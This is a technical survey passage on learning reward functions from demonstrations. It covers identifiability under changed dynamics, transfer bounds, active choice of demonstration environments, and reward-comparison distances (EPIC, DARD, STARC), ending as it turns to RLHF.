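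In stochastic environments, links between states are not enough. Suppose every action leads to one of two states with the same fixed probabilities. The two states are linked, but the demonstrator's choices don't affect which one it reaches, so it behaves the same way whichever state has the higher reward.

In *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble*, Luo, Cao and Yu (2022) argue that the state-only assumption is too strict. Their discriminator instead uses a compressed description of states and actions that contains as little information about the dynamics as possible. They average discriminators from different stages of training so the reward depends less on any one policy. In four simulated robot tasks with changed dynamics, their rewards led to higher true returns than rewards from earlier adversarial methods.

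*Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reuses the transfer tests of Fu, Luo and Levine, which change the dynamics of either the agent's body or its surroundings. It trains new policies on the learned reward without further demonstrations. Passing these tests shows that a reward worked in those environments, but not that it is equivalent to the true reward.

### Watching the demonstrator in several environments

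If a reward depends on the state and action, demonstrations in one environment determine it up to averaged shaping. The shaping terms depend on the dynamics, so demonstrations in a second environment can distinguish between rewards that fit the first demonstrations equally well.

Suppose we watch the robot both before and after someone repairs the door to room A. Let a and b be the potentials of rooms A and B in the old building, and a′ and b′ their potentials in the repaired one. With γ = 0.5, a learned reward that explains the behavior can differ from the true one by these amounts:

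| Action | Difference that explains the old behavior | Difference that explains the behavior after the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | −a/2 | −a′/2 |
| Try to leave A | b/4 − 3a/4 | b′/2 − a′ |
| Stay in B | −b/2 | −b′/2 |
| Leave B | a/2 − b | a′/2 − b′ |

A reward that explains both sets of demonstrations must satisfy both columns, so the entries in each row have to be equal. The rows for staying give a = a′ and b = b′. The row for trying to leave A then becomes b/4 − 3a/4 = b/2 − a, so a = b. With equal potentials, every entry is −a/2, and the learned reward therefore differs from the true one only by a constant.

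For instance, potentials of 0 for A and 4 for B turn the true rewards (1, 0, 6, 0), listed in the order of the table, into the candidate rewards (1, 1, 4, −4). Both sets of rewards explain the old behavior. With the same potentials, the reward for trying to leave A would have to be 2 to explain the behavior after the repair. The candidate gives only 1, so it predicts that the robot leaves A less often than it does, and the new demonstrations rule it out.

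In general, there is one equation for each state and action, with 2|S| unknown potentials. Setting all the potentials equal always solves the equations. The reward is determined up to a constant if and only if there are no other solutions, that is, if the matrix of the equations has rank 2|S| − 1. In *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) attribute this line of work to Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) and the rank condition to Rolland and colleagues (2022). A second discount rate can also help. Watching a robot with a different discount rate in the old building would force a = b too.

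This is stronger than lottery equivalence, since a constant is harmless under all dynamics and discount rates. But it assumes the true reward does not depend on the next state. Suppose the true reward for trying to leave A were −5 for failure and +5 for success. The average reward would be 0 with the old door and 5 with the repaired one, so no reward on states and actions could represent both.

A learner that allows the reward to depend on the next state needs demonstrations in more environments to rule out S′-redistribution. Even demonstrations in every possible environment would not rule out potential shaping, because shaping never changes the behavior of a demonstrator whose discount rate stays the same. The learner can therefore at best identify the reward up to lottery equivalence.

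The demonstrator also has to adapt to each environment. If the robot did not know about the repair and kept its old policy, a learner that assumed the robot knew would look for a reward that makes that policy optimal in both buildings. Log π(a | s) is such a reward, and by the rank condition it is the only one up to a constant. The second environment would then lead the learner to R_adv and appear to confirm it.

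A demonstrator who always acts optimally shows only which actions are best in each environment. A learner who chooses the tasks can still identify the reward. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) credits this result to Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017).

In the robot's door example, suppose we know that staying in A gives a reward of 1 and moving gives 0, but staying in B gives an unknown reward x. The robot tries to leave A when its chance of success is above 1/(x − 1). If we vary that chance and find that the robot's behavior changes at 20%, we can conclude that x = 6. This method cannot compare actions that are never optimal, such as the two destructive actions in the previous section.

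### How different the environments have to be

The rank condition is binary and assumes the learner knows the demonstrator's policy exactly. With finite data, two environments can satisfy it and still be too similar to be useful.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give an example with two states, two actions and a discount factor of 0.9. The true reward is 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 0. In the first environment, the actions have no effect on the next state. In the second, one action in state 0 raises the probability of staying there by β, and the actions otherwise have no effect. The rank condition holds for any β above 0. But if β is tiny, the demonstrator acts almost randomly in both environments, so a learned reward with the opposite sign explains its behavior almost as well as the true reward.

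In the test environment, the agent in state 0 can either stay or move to state 1, which it can never leave. (The paper's main text prints a different formula for these dynamics, but only this version reproduces the paper's numbers.) In state 0, an agent with the true reward moves 79% of the time, while an agent with the learned reward moves 4% of the time. As a result, the true return of the agent with the learned reward, including the entropy bonus, is 4.81 lower than the maximum of about 16.2.

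Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour measure how different two environments are using principal angles, which generalize the angle between two lines. The shaping terms in each environment form a linear subspace. Both subspaces contain the constant functions, so the first angle is always 0. The second angle, θ₂, measures how close the subspaces are to sharing another direction. If θ₂ is small, the rewards that approximately explain both sets of demonstrations form a long, narrow region, like the overlap of two strips that cross at a small angle.

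For two environments, the paper proves that

loss in any new environment ≤ C · ε̂ / sin²(θ₂/2)

where ε̂ is an upper limit on how far the demonstrators are from optimal under the learned reward. When the angle is small, halving it means that ε̂ has to be four times smaller to give the same guarantee. In the paper's analysis of its learning algorithm, this requires about sixteen times as many demonstrations.

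Repairing the robot's door completely gives a second angle of 8.2 degrees, while raising the chance of success from 50% to 51% gives only 0.19 degrees. With the smaller angle, the learned reward would have to explain the demonstrations about 1,900 times more accurately to give the same guarantee, if C stayed the same.

C is often very large. If rewards are between −1 and 1, the discount rate is 0.9 and the temperature is 1, the paper's formula for C includes a factor of e²⁰, or about 485 million. The bound gives a sufficient condition for the worst case, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour leave open the question of when better constants are possible.

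They also prove that with a single demonstrator, if the new environment is close to the old one, the loss can come only from imperfect demonstration data and the change in dynamics. The part due to the change is at most proportional to D² · sin²(θ_max), where θ_max is the largest principal angle between the environments and D is the largest distance between any two rewards the learner considers.

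If the developer limits the size of the rewards, a small enough change in the dynamics can cause only a small loss. This is consistent with the theorem that an arbitrarily small change can reverse the policy ordering, because the learned reward in that theorem can grow as the change shrinks.

The paper tests its theory in a gridworld where wind blows an agent off course. The learner observed between 1,000 and 1,000,000 demonstrations from each of two demonstrators, one in a north wind and the other in an east wind. One test environment had a south wind, and the other had no wind and rearranged actions. As the wind got stronger, the second angle grew and the learned reward transferred better to both test environments.

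### Choosing where to watch the demonstrator

Villin and colleagues ask which environments a robotics lab should use for demonstrations, a practical question that the rank condition does not answer. The lab can easily change an object's weight or friction, but every demonstration takes a skilled operator's time.

In each of n rounds of this setup, the learner chooses dynamics from a finite set and observes m demonstrations under them. The reward is a weighted sum of known features of states and actions, so the learner only has to estimate the weights. The demonstrator is entropy-regularized with a known temperature.

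For each environment, the method calculates how much small changes in the weights would alter the optimal policy. Changes that amount to shaping have no effect, so no number of demonstrations from that environment can reveal them. Other changes have a large effect and are easy to detect. The method adds up this information over past rounds to get a region of plausible weights, which is narrow in the directions the demonstrations have revealed and wide in the others.

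In the method's warm-up phase, the learner cycles through all available environments to get a rough estimate of the unknown reward, because the policy's sensitivity depends on that reward. In the active phase, it updates its estimate after every round and chooses the environment with the largest information gain, which would reveal the most about directions that are still uncertain. Because the same quantity appears in the upper bound on the loss in each environment, the learner requests demonstrations where its guarantee is weakest.

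#### The guarantee

The main theorem applies if the warm-up takes up at most half of the rounds and m is not too large. With high probability, the loss in every available environment is then at most of the order of

d⋆ · d_U / (n · m)

up to logarithmic factors. Here n · m is the total number of demonstrations, so doubling it roughly halves the bound. The number d_U counts the independent directions of the reward that the available environments can reveal together, and d⋆ measures the noise in the demonstrations relative to the information they contain. The number of available environments affects only the length of the warm-up. If the learner cycled through them for all n rounds, the paper's analysis would give a bound with that number in place of d_U.

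A second theorem covers any dynamics, including ones that were never available to the learner. Its guarantee includes a bias term for directions of the reward that matter in the new environment but cannot be learned from any of the available environments. More demonstrations do not reduce this bias, so the guarantee is limited by the set of environments the developer starts with. For example, if every available building had the robot's old door, no selection rule would help.

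The warm-up condition is also far from practical. The experiments use 100-step demonstrations, an inverse temperature of 20 and one demonstration per round. With those settings, the theorem requires a warm-up of more than ten million demonstrations, but the experiments use 100 in total. Their results therefore support the selection rule but do not test the bound.

The paper extends its theorems to demonstrators who act on a slightly wrong reward. The learned reward transfers about as well as the demonstrator performs, however many demonstrations the learner collects. If the learner has the wrong temperature, the extra loss grows with the square of the relative error, so a 20% error adds about four times as much loss as a 10% error. This assumes that the demonstrator follows the same wrong reward in every environment, so the result does not cover a robot that does not know its door has been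 repaired.

#### The experiments

In the first set of experiments, each environment had 20 states and 5 actions, and the learner could choose from 10 deterministic environments. The environments in the "uniformly diverse" sets were meant to differ to a similar degree, while the "arbitrarily diverse" sets included some that were similar and others that were unlike the rest. After 100 demonstrations, Villin and colleagues tested the learned rewards in 1,000 new stochastic environments. The table gives the largest loss across these environments, multiplied by 100 and averaged over 20 runs.

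| Method | Uniformly diverse | Arbitrarily diverse |
|---|---|---|
| Active selection without warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Warm-up, then active selection | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Environment design (an earlier active method) | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Cycling through all environments | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Reward learned in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Copying the demonstrator in one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
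| Imitation across several environments (RIME) | 4.91 | 24.47 |
| Adversarial imitation in one environment (GAIL) | 26.62 | 96.06 |

When the environments were uniformly diverse, most of the improvement came from using several of them. Cycling through them reduced the loss from 18.18 to 3.15, and active selection reduced it only a little further. In the arbitrarily diverse sets, active selection without a warm-up had a 36% lower loss than cycling.

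When the demonstrations came from a single environment, learning a reward worked worse than copying the demonstrator's policy. This agrees with the theory, because a reward learned from one environment may contain arbitrary shaping for that environment's dynamics.

The paper also reports that the second principal angle averages 0.57 radians in the arbitrarily diverse sets but only 0.03 in the uniformly diverse sets, although the search that generated the uniformly diverse sets had a target of about 0.79. Unless 0.03 is a misprint, comparing environments in pairs can greatly underestimate how much ten of them reveal together.

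In the second set of experiments, an agent moved through mazes of 49 cells and received a reward for waiting at any of three goals. The learner could choose from 100 mazes, about a third of which had no route to any goal. With active selection and no warm-up, it needed 20 demonstrations to match what cycling achieved with 100. The version with a warm-up caught up after about 60.

The active learner often chose mazes with no route to a goal. In an open layout, a demonstrator who cannot reach any goal moves at random, which shows that all the cells it can reach have the same reward. A demonstrator's failure can therefore be informative if the learner knows the task was impossible.

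Removing the warm-up reduced the number of demonstrations needed in every maze setting that Villin and colleagues tried. In the arbitrarily diverse random environments, spending a third of the rounds on the warm-up increased the loss by about 15%. Choosing all environments in advance worked fairly well in the random environments, but in the mazes it did worse than cycling. All of these environments were small enough to solve exactly, and Villin and colleagues leave larger ones, with neural networks as reward models, to future work.

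### Agents that do not fully optimize the learned reward

Most of these guarantees cover an agent that follows the exact entropy-regularized optimal policy for the learned reward. If the data determine the true reward exactly up to a constant, the guarantees also cover every other agent, because adding a constant to the reward changes every policy's return by the same amount. With finite data, we need a bound on the error in the learned reward itself.

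Suppose that, after adding a suitable constant, the learned reward is within δ of the true reward for every state and action. The return of any policy then differs by at most δ/(1 − γ) between the two rewards, apart from a constant shift. Regret compares two policies, so

true regret ≤ learned regret + 2δ/(1 − γ)

This bound holds under all dynamics, whether the agent stopped early or could not represent a better policy. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, an agent with a regret of 0.5 under the learned reward has a regret of at most 0.7 under the true reward. The bound only adds a fixed amount to the learned regret, whereas the κ bound for optimality-equivalent rewards multiplies it by a factor that can be arbitrarily large.

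The proof of Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's theorem for two demonstrators bounds this kind of error, so the theorem extends to near-optimal agents. The extension is weaker because halving the error in the reward quarters their bound for an exactly optimal agent but only halves the term added for a near-optimal one.

The same reasoning extends Villin and colleagues' guarantee to near-optimal agents in the available environments. The parts of the reward that an environment cannot reveal do not affect how policies compare there, and the demonstrations limit the error in the other parts. In a new environment, the unrevealed parts can matter, and only the size of the rewards the learner considers limits their error.

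Hao and colleagues bound regret only for the policy their method computes from its estimated action values. The decomposability argument for adversarial IRL assumes that training has matched the demonstrator exactly, so it gives no value of δ for a discriminator that has reached only an approximate match.

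## Scoring policies and measuring how far two rewards differ

Developers also use learned rewards to score existing behavior, for example to choose between two finished agents or to report how much a new version has improved. The candidates may not include an optimal policy, so the usefulness of the scores depends on how well the learned and true rewards agree on the policies being compared.

The bound at the end of the previous section measures disagreement between rewards by δ, the largest error in the reward for any state and action. The bound is valid, but δ is a poor measure of similarity. Multiplying the true reward by 10 can make δ huge without changing the ranking of policies. δ is also tiny whenever both rewards are tiny, even if they rank all policies in opposite orders.

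### What a score has to get right

A learned reward can share an optimal policy with the true reward and still misrank policies that make different mistakes, as the robot's *Shuttle* and *Stay put* showed.

A developer who wants to know how much better one policy is than another needs more than the ordering. If two rewards are ordering equivalent, the learned return is a positive multiple of the true return plus a constant, but the developer knows neither number. Under the robot's original reward, *Settle* earns 4 and *Stay put* earns 2. Potential shaping changes these returns to 2 and 0, so *Settle* no longer earns twice as much, and scaling the original reward by 10 increases the difference from 2 to 20. Under all three rewards, the increase in return from *Shuttle* to *Stay put* equals the increase from *Stay put* to *Settle*. If the developer knows the true returns of two policies, and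 those returns differ, they can work out the multiple and the constant and then calculate the true return of any other policy from its learned return.

Single trajectories are harder to score than policies. Shaping lowers a trajectory's return by the potential of its first state, so it preserves the ranking of trajectories that start in the same state but can change the ranking of those that don't. Suppose one robot starts in B and stays there, for a true return of 12, while another starts in A, gets through the door at the first attempt and then stays in B, for a true return of 6. Shaping with V* as the potential changes these returns to 12 − 12 = 0 and 6 − 4 = 2, which gives the worse trajectory the higher score.

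S′-redistribution can reverse the ranking of two trajectories even when they start in the same state. Suppose the learned reward gives −5 for a failed attempt to leave A and +5 for a successful one. A robot that fails once, succeeds and then stays in B has a true return of 3 but a learned return of −5 + 2.5 + 3 = 0.5. A robot that stays in A has a return of 2 under both rewards. The gains and losses cancel only when averaged over a policy's trajectories. Scoring individual trajectories from a common start state therefore requires lottery equivalence, and if the start states differ, the potential must also be the same in all of them.

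This affects a common informal check, in which researchers plot episode returns under one reward against those under another. Gleave and colleagues show that with at least two start states, suitable shaping of both rewards can bring the correlation in such a plot arbitrarily close to 1 or −1. In a simple task where an agent moves along a line toward a target, a distance based on this correlation was 0.56, on a scale from 0 to 1, for two rewards that differ only by shaping and scaling.

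### What a trained agent reveals about its reward

If an agent trained on a learned reward behaves well, this shows that one policy with a high learned return also has a high true return. In the three-action example, a fully trained agent behaves well with the learned reward (10, 0, 9), as it would with any other reward that ranks the first action first.

The test is even weaker if the agent trained while its reward was being learned. That agent trained on earlier versions of the reward, and its good behavior may come more from them than from the final version. A stricter test freezes the final reward and trains a new agent on it from scratch.

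#### Retraining in a maze

Gleave and colleagues ran this test in a simulated maze where an agent must get around a wall to reach a goal. They learned rewards by four methods, using data generated from the true reward. For each learned reward, they trained new agents with nine random seeds, both in the original maze and in one where the wall had moved. The table gives average true returns.

| Reward | Agent trained alongside the reward | New agent, original maze | New agent, changed maze |
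|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | – | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Regression on reward labels | – | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Comparisons of trajectories | – | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| Adversarial IRL, state-only reward | −5.43 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Adversarial IRL, state-action reward | −5.05 | −30.7 | −29.0 |

The agents that trained alongside the adversarial IRL rewards did about as well as an agent trained on the true reward. New agents trained on the same learned rewards failed badly, even in the maze where the rewards were learned. Using a state-only reward, which can help with transfer in theory, did not prevent this. The new agents probably failed because the rewards were reasonable for the transitions the original agents made but not for those a new agent makes while still learning.

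#### Retraining after more optimization

McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) devoted *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* to retraining. They learned rewards from comparisons between segments of behavior, with synthetic labels based on a known true reward. Their main task was HalfCheetah, in which a simulated two-legged body learns to run. Every run used 2,000 comparisons of 50-step segments, but they varied how long the original agent trained, up to 8 million steps. For each amount of training, they learned ten rewards and trained five new agents on each.

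More training made the original agents better but the new agents worse. With 1 million steps of training, the segments covered a wide range of true rewards, whereas with 8 million nearly all came from an agent that already ran well. McKinney and colleagues hypothesize that new agents did worse because the reward learned after longer training contained little information about how to get from bad behavior to good, which a new agent needs first. In HalfCheetah, they also cannot rule out that a new agent failed to optimize a reward whose best policy was fine.

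They could rule this out in gridworlds, where they computed the new agent's policy exactly, with a small entropy bonus. In one 400-cell gridworld, a wall with a narrow gap separated two rooms, and the true reward was for staying in the inside room. The original agents rarely went outside, so the data contained little information about rewards there, and the learned reward sometimes had a false peak in the outside room. Over 20 seeds, some new agents did much better than the original ones, but almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero. When the reward was the average of five separately trained networks, every new agent did at least as well as the original. The original agents' performance hardly changed, so a developer who checked only those agents would have seen no benefit from averaging.

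In another gridworld, training the original agent for longer did not harm new agents. All of these tasks have simple true rewards, and McKinney and colleagues say it is unclear whether the same causes operate in larger tasks. The experiments also don't isolate a pair of rewards with exactly the same optimal policies, but they show that good behavior by one trained agent is weak evidence about the rest of the reward.

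### EPIC and the problem of coverage

A developer with access to the true reward, as in a benchmark, can compare the two reward functions directly. Gleave and colleagues proposed a two-step method for this, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison).

The first step removes potential shaping by replacing each reward with

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γ · R(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γ · R(S, A, S′)]

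where S and S′ are states and A is an action, all drawn independently from fixed distributions. If someone raises the potential of s′, the reward for arriving there goes up by γ times the increase, but the average reward for leaving s′ goes down by the same increase. The added terms weigh these changes so that they cancel. Two rewards that differ only by shaping therefore become identical.

The second step computes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen *coverage distribution* of transitions, and converts it into a distance:

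EPIC distance = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

Positive scaling doesn't change correlation, so the distance is 0 between rewards that differ only by shaping and positive scaling, and 1 between a reward and its negative.

#### Low error on the data, high regret

The choice of coverage distribution matters, as Gleave and colleagues showed with a reward they called Mirage. Mirage equals the true reward in the maze except near one state on the far side of the wall, where it is higher than at the goal. Measured on transitions from an expert, its EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.00005, the same as when they compared the true reward with itself. On transitions from a random policy, the distance was 0.017, less than half that of the regression reward, even though agents trained on the regression reward did well. New agents trained on Mirage had an average true return of −30.4. Only a mixture of expert and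 random behavior reached the false goal often enough to reveal the problem, and it gave a distance of 0.397.

A learned reward with low average error can thus still lead to high regret. Suppose a worthless action appears once in every 1,000 steps of the data, and its learned reward is 20 instead of 0. If all other rewards are correct and none is above 10, the average error is 0.02, but an agent that optimizes the learned reward takes the worthless action every time.

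Let ε be the average absolute error on the data, and suppose a policy makes each transition at most K times as often as it appears in the data, where frequencies are discounted and normalized to sum to 1. The error in that policy's return is then at most Kε/(1 − γ). In the example, K = 1,000, so an average error of 0.02 on the data allows an error of 20 per step.

This favors using a reward to score finished policies over using it to train new ones. Before scoring, a developer can estimate K by checking how often the policies do things that are rare in the data. During training, the policy keeps changing, and optimization pulls it toward transitions whose rewards are too high.

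The same factor K appears in EPIC's regret bound. If R₁ and R₂ have optimal policies π₁ and π₂, and neither policy makes any transition at any time step with more than K times its probability in the coverage distribution, then

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ 16K · ‖R₁‖₂ · (EPIC distance) / (1 − γ)

For ten states, four actions and uniform coverage, K can be as high as 400. With that K, γ = 0.9 and rewards of 1 or −1, the right-hand side is 64,000 times the distance. No policy can lose more than 20, so the bound is informative only if the distance is below about 0.0003.

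#### Transitions that never happen

EPIC does not use the environment's dynamics, so the averages in its first step include impossible transitions, such as a household robot teleporting across a room. Including them makes sense if the dynamics may change in any way, but a learned reward has never been fitted to such transitions, so its values there are arbitrary.

Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, proposed DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance) to avoid this. It replaces EPIC's first step with

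C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γ · R(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γ · R(S′, A, S″)]

where S′ is now a state that can follow s, and S″ a state that can follow s′. Most of the transitions in the formula can therefore occur. The last term still pairs S′ with a successor of s′, which may be impossible, but the two states are at least close together.

They tested both distances on a simulated robot arm that reaches for a target. Agents trained on a reward learned by regression reached a true return of 82.3, compared with 82.4 for agents trained on the true reward. Agents trained on a reward learned from comparisons reached only 32.8. On data from a random policy, EPIC wrongly put this worse reward closer to the true one, at a distance of 0.165, than the better reward, at 0.182. DARD ordered them correctly, with 0.064 for the worse reward and 0.050 for the better one, although this small difference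 barely reflects how much worse the agents performed. They also report that DARD works poorly when all transitions available from a state have nearly the same reward, because small errors in the learned reward then dominate the comparison. This happens in robot tasks with short time steps and smooth rewards, including the maze that Gleave and colleagues used.

### STARC

EPIC and DARD remove shaping and scaling but not S′-redistribution, which also leaves the ordering of policies unchanged. In the two-room robot example, the original reward and the version with −5 for failure and +5 for success give every policy the same return. Their EPIC distance is still 0.41 if impossible transitions have a reward of 0 and all eight transitions count equally.

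The EPIC distance can also be small when two rewards rank all policies in opposite orders. Suppose we change both the robot's reward and its negative to give 1,000 for choosing to stay in A but ending up in B. This never happens, so the added reward doesn't change how either one ranks policies, but it dominates the correlation and brings the EPIC distance down to 0.007.

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, define a family of distances that avoid both errors. Given the environment's dynamics and discount rate, a STARC distance takes three steps:

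1. *Canonicalize.* Map each reward linearly to a standard form, so that two rewards have the same form exactly when they differ by potential shaping and S′-redistribution.
2. *Normalize.* Divide each standard form by its size, unless it is zero everywhere. This removes positive scaling.
3. *Measure.* Compute the distance between the results.

One way to canonicalize is to choose any policy π, such as random choice, compute its value V^π(s) in each state under the given reward, and use V^π as the potential before averaging over next states:

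c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V^π(s) + γ · V^π(S′)]

For the robot and a random π, this gives the rewards from the previous section, which averaged 0 in each room and failed behind the worse door. They are sound for comparing rewards under the old dynamics, but not for use as a reward under different dynamics.

With one state, subtracting V^π and adding γV^π amounts to subtracting the average reward, and the three-action example takes only a few lines. For the true reward (10, 9, 0) and the learned reward (10, 0, 9):

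- The standard forms are the directions computed earlier, (3.67, 2.67, −6.33) and (3.67, −6.33, 2.67).
- Both have a length of 7.79, the square root of the sum of squares. Dividing by it gives (0.47, 0.34, −0.81) and (0.47, −0.81, 0.34).
- The distance between these two points is 1.63. The largest possible distance is 2, so on a scale from 0 to 1 it is 0.82.

For comparison, (9, 10, 0), which has the wrong optimal action but ranks the actions almost correctly, is 0.09 away from the true reward. Two rewards with the same optimal policy can therefore be nine times as far apart as two with different optimal policies. EPIC and DARD also give 0.82 and 0.09 here if all actions are weighted equally, because a problem with one state has no dynamics for them to treat differently.

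This doesn't match how researchers describe these distances. Wulfe and colleagues write that the similarity they care about is the extent to which two rewards induce the same optimal policies, and *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025), which builds on EPIC, likewise calls rewards equivalent because they yield the same optimal policies. But their distances ignore shaping and scaling, which preserve the whole ordering of policies, and still count changes that preserve only the optimal policies as differences.

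STARC is also useful for checking transfer because it depends on the dynamics. The robot's learned reward is −30 for failing to leave A and +30 for succeeding. Its distance from the true reward is 0 under the old dynamics, but 0.70 when recomputed for a repaired door that always opens.

### Soundness and completeness

A distance is useful only if it limits how much can go wrong. Skalse and colleagues call a distance d *sound* if there is a constant U such that, for all rewards and for any two policies with J₂(π₂) ≥ J₂(π₁),

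J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U · (max J₁ − min J₁) · d(R₁, R₂)

If a developer replaces π₁ with π₂ because π₂ does at least as well under R₂, the loss under R₁, as a share of the range of returns, is at most a fixed multiple of the distance between the two rewards. This bound holds even if neither policy is optimal.

A distance is *complete* if there is also a positive constant L such that, for any two rewards, some pair of policies with J₂(π₂) ≥ J₂(π₁) satisfies

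J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≥ L · (max J₁ − min J₁) · d(R₁, R₂)

The distance must also be 0 if all policies tie under both rewards. It is sound if a small distance rules out large losses, and complete if a large distance always reflects a possible loss.

All STARC distances are sound and complete. For soundness, there is a short argument when steps 2 and 3 use ordinary Euclidean length. Let u₁ and u₂ be the normalized standard forms, and η₁ and η₂ the occupancy measures of the two policies. Since J₂(π₂) ≥ J₂(π₁), the product (η₁ − η₂) · u₂ is at most 0, and therefore

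(η₁ − η₂) · u₁ ≤ (η₁ − η₂) · (u₁ − u₂) ≤ ‖η₁ − η₂‖ · d(R₁, R₂)

Multiplying by the length of R₁'s standard form turns the left side into J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂). That length is at most a constant times the range of J₁, and the distance between occupancy measures is bounded, which gives U.

EPIC is neither sound nor complete in this sense. This is consistent with its regret bound, which limits the loss relative to the size of R₁, because that size can be huge even if the rewards that actually occur are small. DARD can also be incomplete. Skalse and colleagues describe an environment where the agent cycles through three states in a fixed order whatever it does, so all policies tie. They compare two rewards that differ only on impossible transitions, and the DARD distance between them is positive.

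Gleave and colleagues argued that no distance can give a lower bound on regret in arbitrary environments, since in some environments actions make no difference. STARC does not contradict this, because it measures distance relative to one environment. If actions make no difference in that environment, every standard form is 0, so every distance is also 0.

#### What a distance of zero must mean

Any distance that is sound and complete is zero exactly when two rewards are ordering equivalent. The proof needs only the two definitions.

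Suppose d(R₁, R₂) = 0. By soundness, whenever J₂(π₂) ≥ J₂(π₁), the loss J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) is at most 0, so J₁(π₂) ≥ J₁(π₁). Because d is symmetric, the same holds with the rewards exchanged, so R₁ and R₂ order policies identically.

Suppose the orderings are identical. Whenever J₂(π₂) ≥ J₂(π₁), J₁(π₂) ≥ J₁(π₁) also holds, so no such pair of policies produces a loss. By completeness, some such pair has a loss of at least L times the range of J₁ times the distance, so the distance or the range must be 0. If the range is 0, all policies tie under R₁ and hence under R₂, and the distance is 0 by the additional condition.

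A distance that treats all rewards with the same optimal policies as identical therefore cannot be sound. In the three-action example, always taking the third action has a learned return of 9 per step and a true return of 0. Taking the first action 90% of the time and the second 10% of the time has the same learned return but a true return of 9.9. A developer who relies on the learned reward has no reason to object to switching from the second policy to the first, even though the switch loses 99% of the true range. Since the distance between the two rewards is 0, no constant multiple of it can bound this loss.

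Skalse and colleagues also prove that any two sound and complete distances are within constant factors of each other. The exact distance still depends on the choices made in the three steps. In the example, canonicalizing with the policy that always takes the first action, rather than the random policy, changes the distance from 0.82 to 0.63.

### How well the distances predict regret

To test the theory, Skalse and colleagues generated random MDPs with 32 states, 4 actions and a discount rate of 0.95. They compared 49,152 pairs of random rewards using 223 measures, and computed how strongly each measure correlated with regret. When all three used Euclidean lengths, the correlation was 0.856 for STARC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.778 for EPIC. STARC's canonicalization method did better than EPIC's in 40 of 42 combinations of normalization and distance.

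The correlations also depended on how length was measured. Using sums of absolute values raised STARC's correlation to 0.873, while one unfavorable combination lowered the correlation for EPIC's method from 0.778 to 0.052.

This experiment measured only the regret from following a policy that is optimal for the other reward. The results therefore support STARC as a predictor for fully trained agents, but they don't test its main theoretical advantage, which concerns arbitrary pairs of policies. Random pairs of rewards also rarely share an optimal policy, so the experiment provides little evidence about rewards that share one but rank other policies differently.

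A second experiment used a robot arm with continuous states and actions, which meant the distance had to be estimated from samples. On a scale from 0 to 2, the estimates were 0.90 for a shaped version of the true reward, 1.26 for a reward with a second, less valuable target, 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the negative of the true reward. The estimates are in the expected order, but the correct values are 0 for the shaped reward and 2 for the negated one. Such estimates can rank candidate rewards but are too noisy to use in a regret bound.

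### Whether the whole ranking is too much to ask

Ordering equivalence can be too strict, because it counts policies that no sensible agent will ever follow. Suppose the true rewards of four actions are (10, 9, −100, −1,000), and the learned reward swaps the last two. The STARC distance is 0.75, almost as large as in the three-action example. But a softmax agent with β = 1 practically never takes either disastrous action, and earns 9.73 whichever reward it follows. Completeness guarantees that a large distance reflects a possible loss for some pair of policies, but it doesn't guarantee that any agent will follow policies close to those two. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of regret is fairly strong and suggest that a weaker one might allow more permissive distances.

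Another response is to use a separate distance for each purpose. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) defines several. One is zero for any two rewards that have the same optimal policies under given dynamics. This distance suits a developer who will compute an optimal policy in that environment, but for the reason given above, it cannot be sound for other uses.

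The objection is weaker against a small distance than against exact equivalence. The learned reward doesn't need to rank every pair of policies correctly if the wrongly ranked pairs are nearly equal in value. The reward (9, 10, 0) puts the wrong action first, but with the example's numbers, the soundness argument limits the loss from any switch of policies to 20% of the true range, and the actual worst case is 19%.

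It is also hard to know in advance which policies are irrelevant. In the retraining experiments, the new agents needed guidance in regions that the original agents had stopped visiting. To exclude the two disastrous actions from the comparison, a developer would have to know that both are disastrous, which is information about the true reward of suboptimal actions.

The guarantee weakens quickly as distances grow. For (10, 0, 9), the same calculation limits the loss to 180% of the range, which rules out no possible loss. In that environment, when the true reward is (10, 9, 0), the bound is uninformative at distances above about 0.45. For the earlier example with 101 actions, where half of the other actions are nearly as good as the best and half are worthless, this threshold falls to about 0.07 because the constant grows with the number of actions.

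Computing any of these distances also requires evaluating the true reward. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends the distances mainly for offline evaluation on data sets that include the true reward. When evaluating the true reward takes a lot of resources, Gleave and colleagues suggest carefully building one proxy, for example from a large human data set. If the proxy is within ε of the true reward, a candidate reward at distance d from the proxy is at most d + ε from the true reward.

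If there is nothing to compare with, they suggest looking for clusters of similar rewards learned by different methods, since an error is less likely when the methods produce similar results. This works only if the methods do not share a source of error. For example, several algorithms that learn from the same demonstrations in one building could all learn R_adv, which fails as soon as the door changes.

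## Fine-tuning language models with a learned reward

Many language model developers use learned rewards in *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare responses to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to give the preferred response a higher score. The developer then trains the language model to produce responses that score well. The prompt x is the state, a complete response y is the action, and the language model is the policy π(y | x).

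### Partial optimization by design

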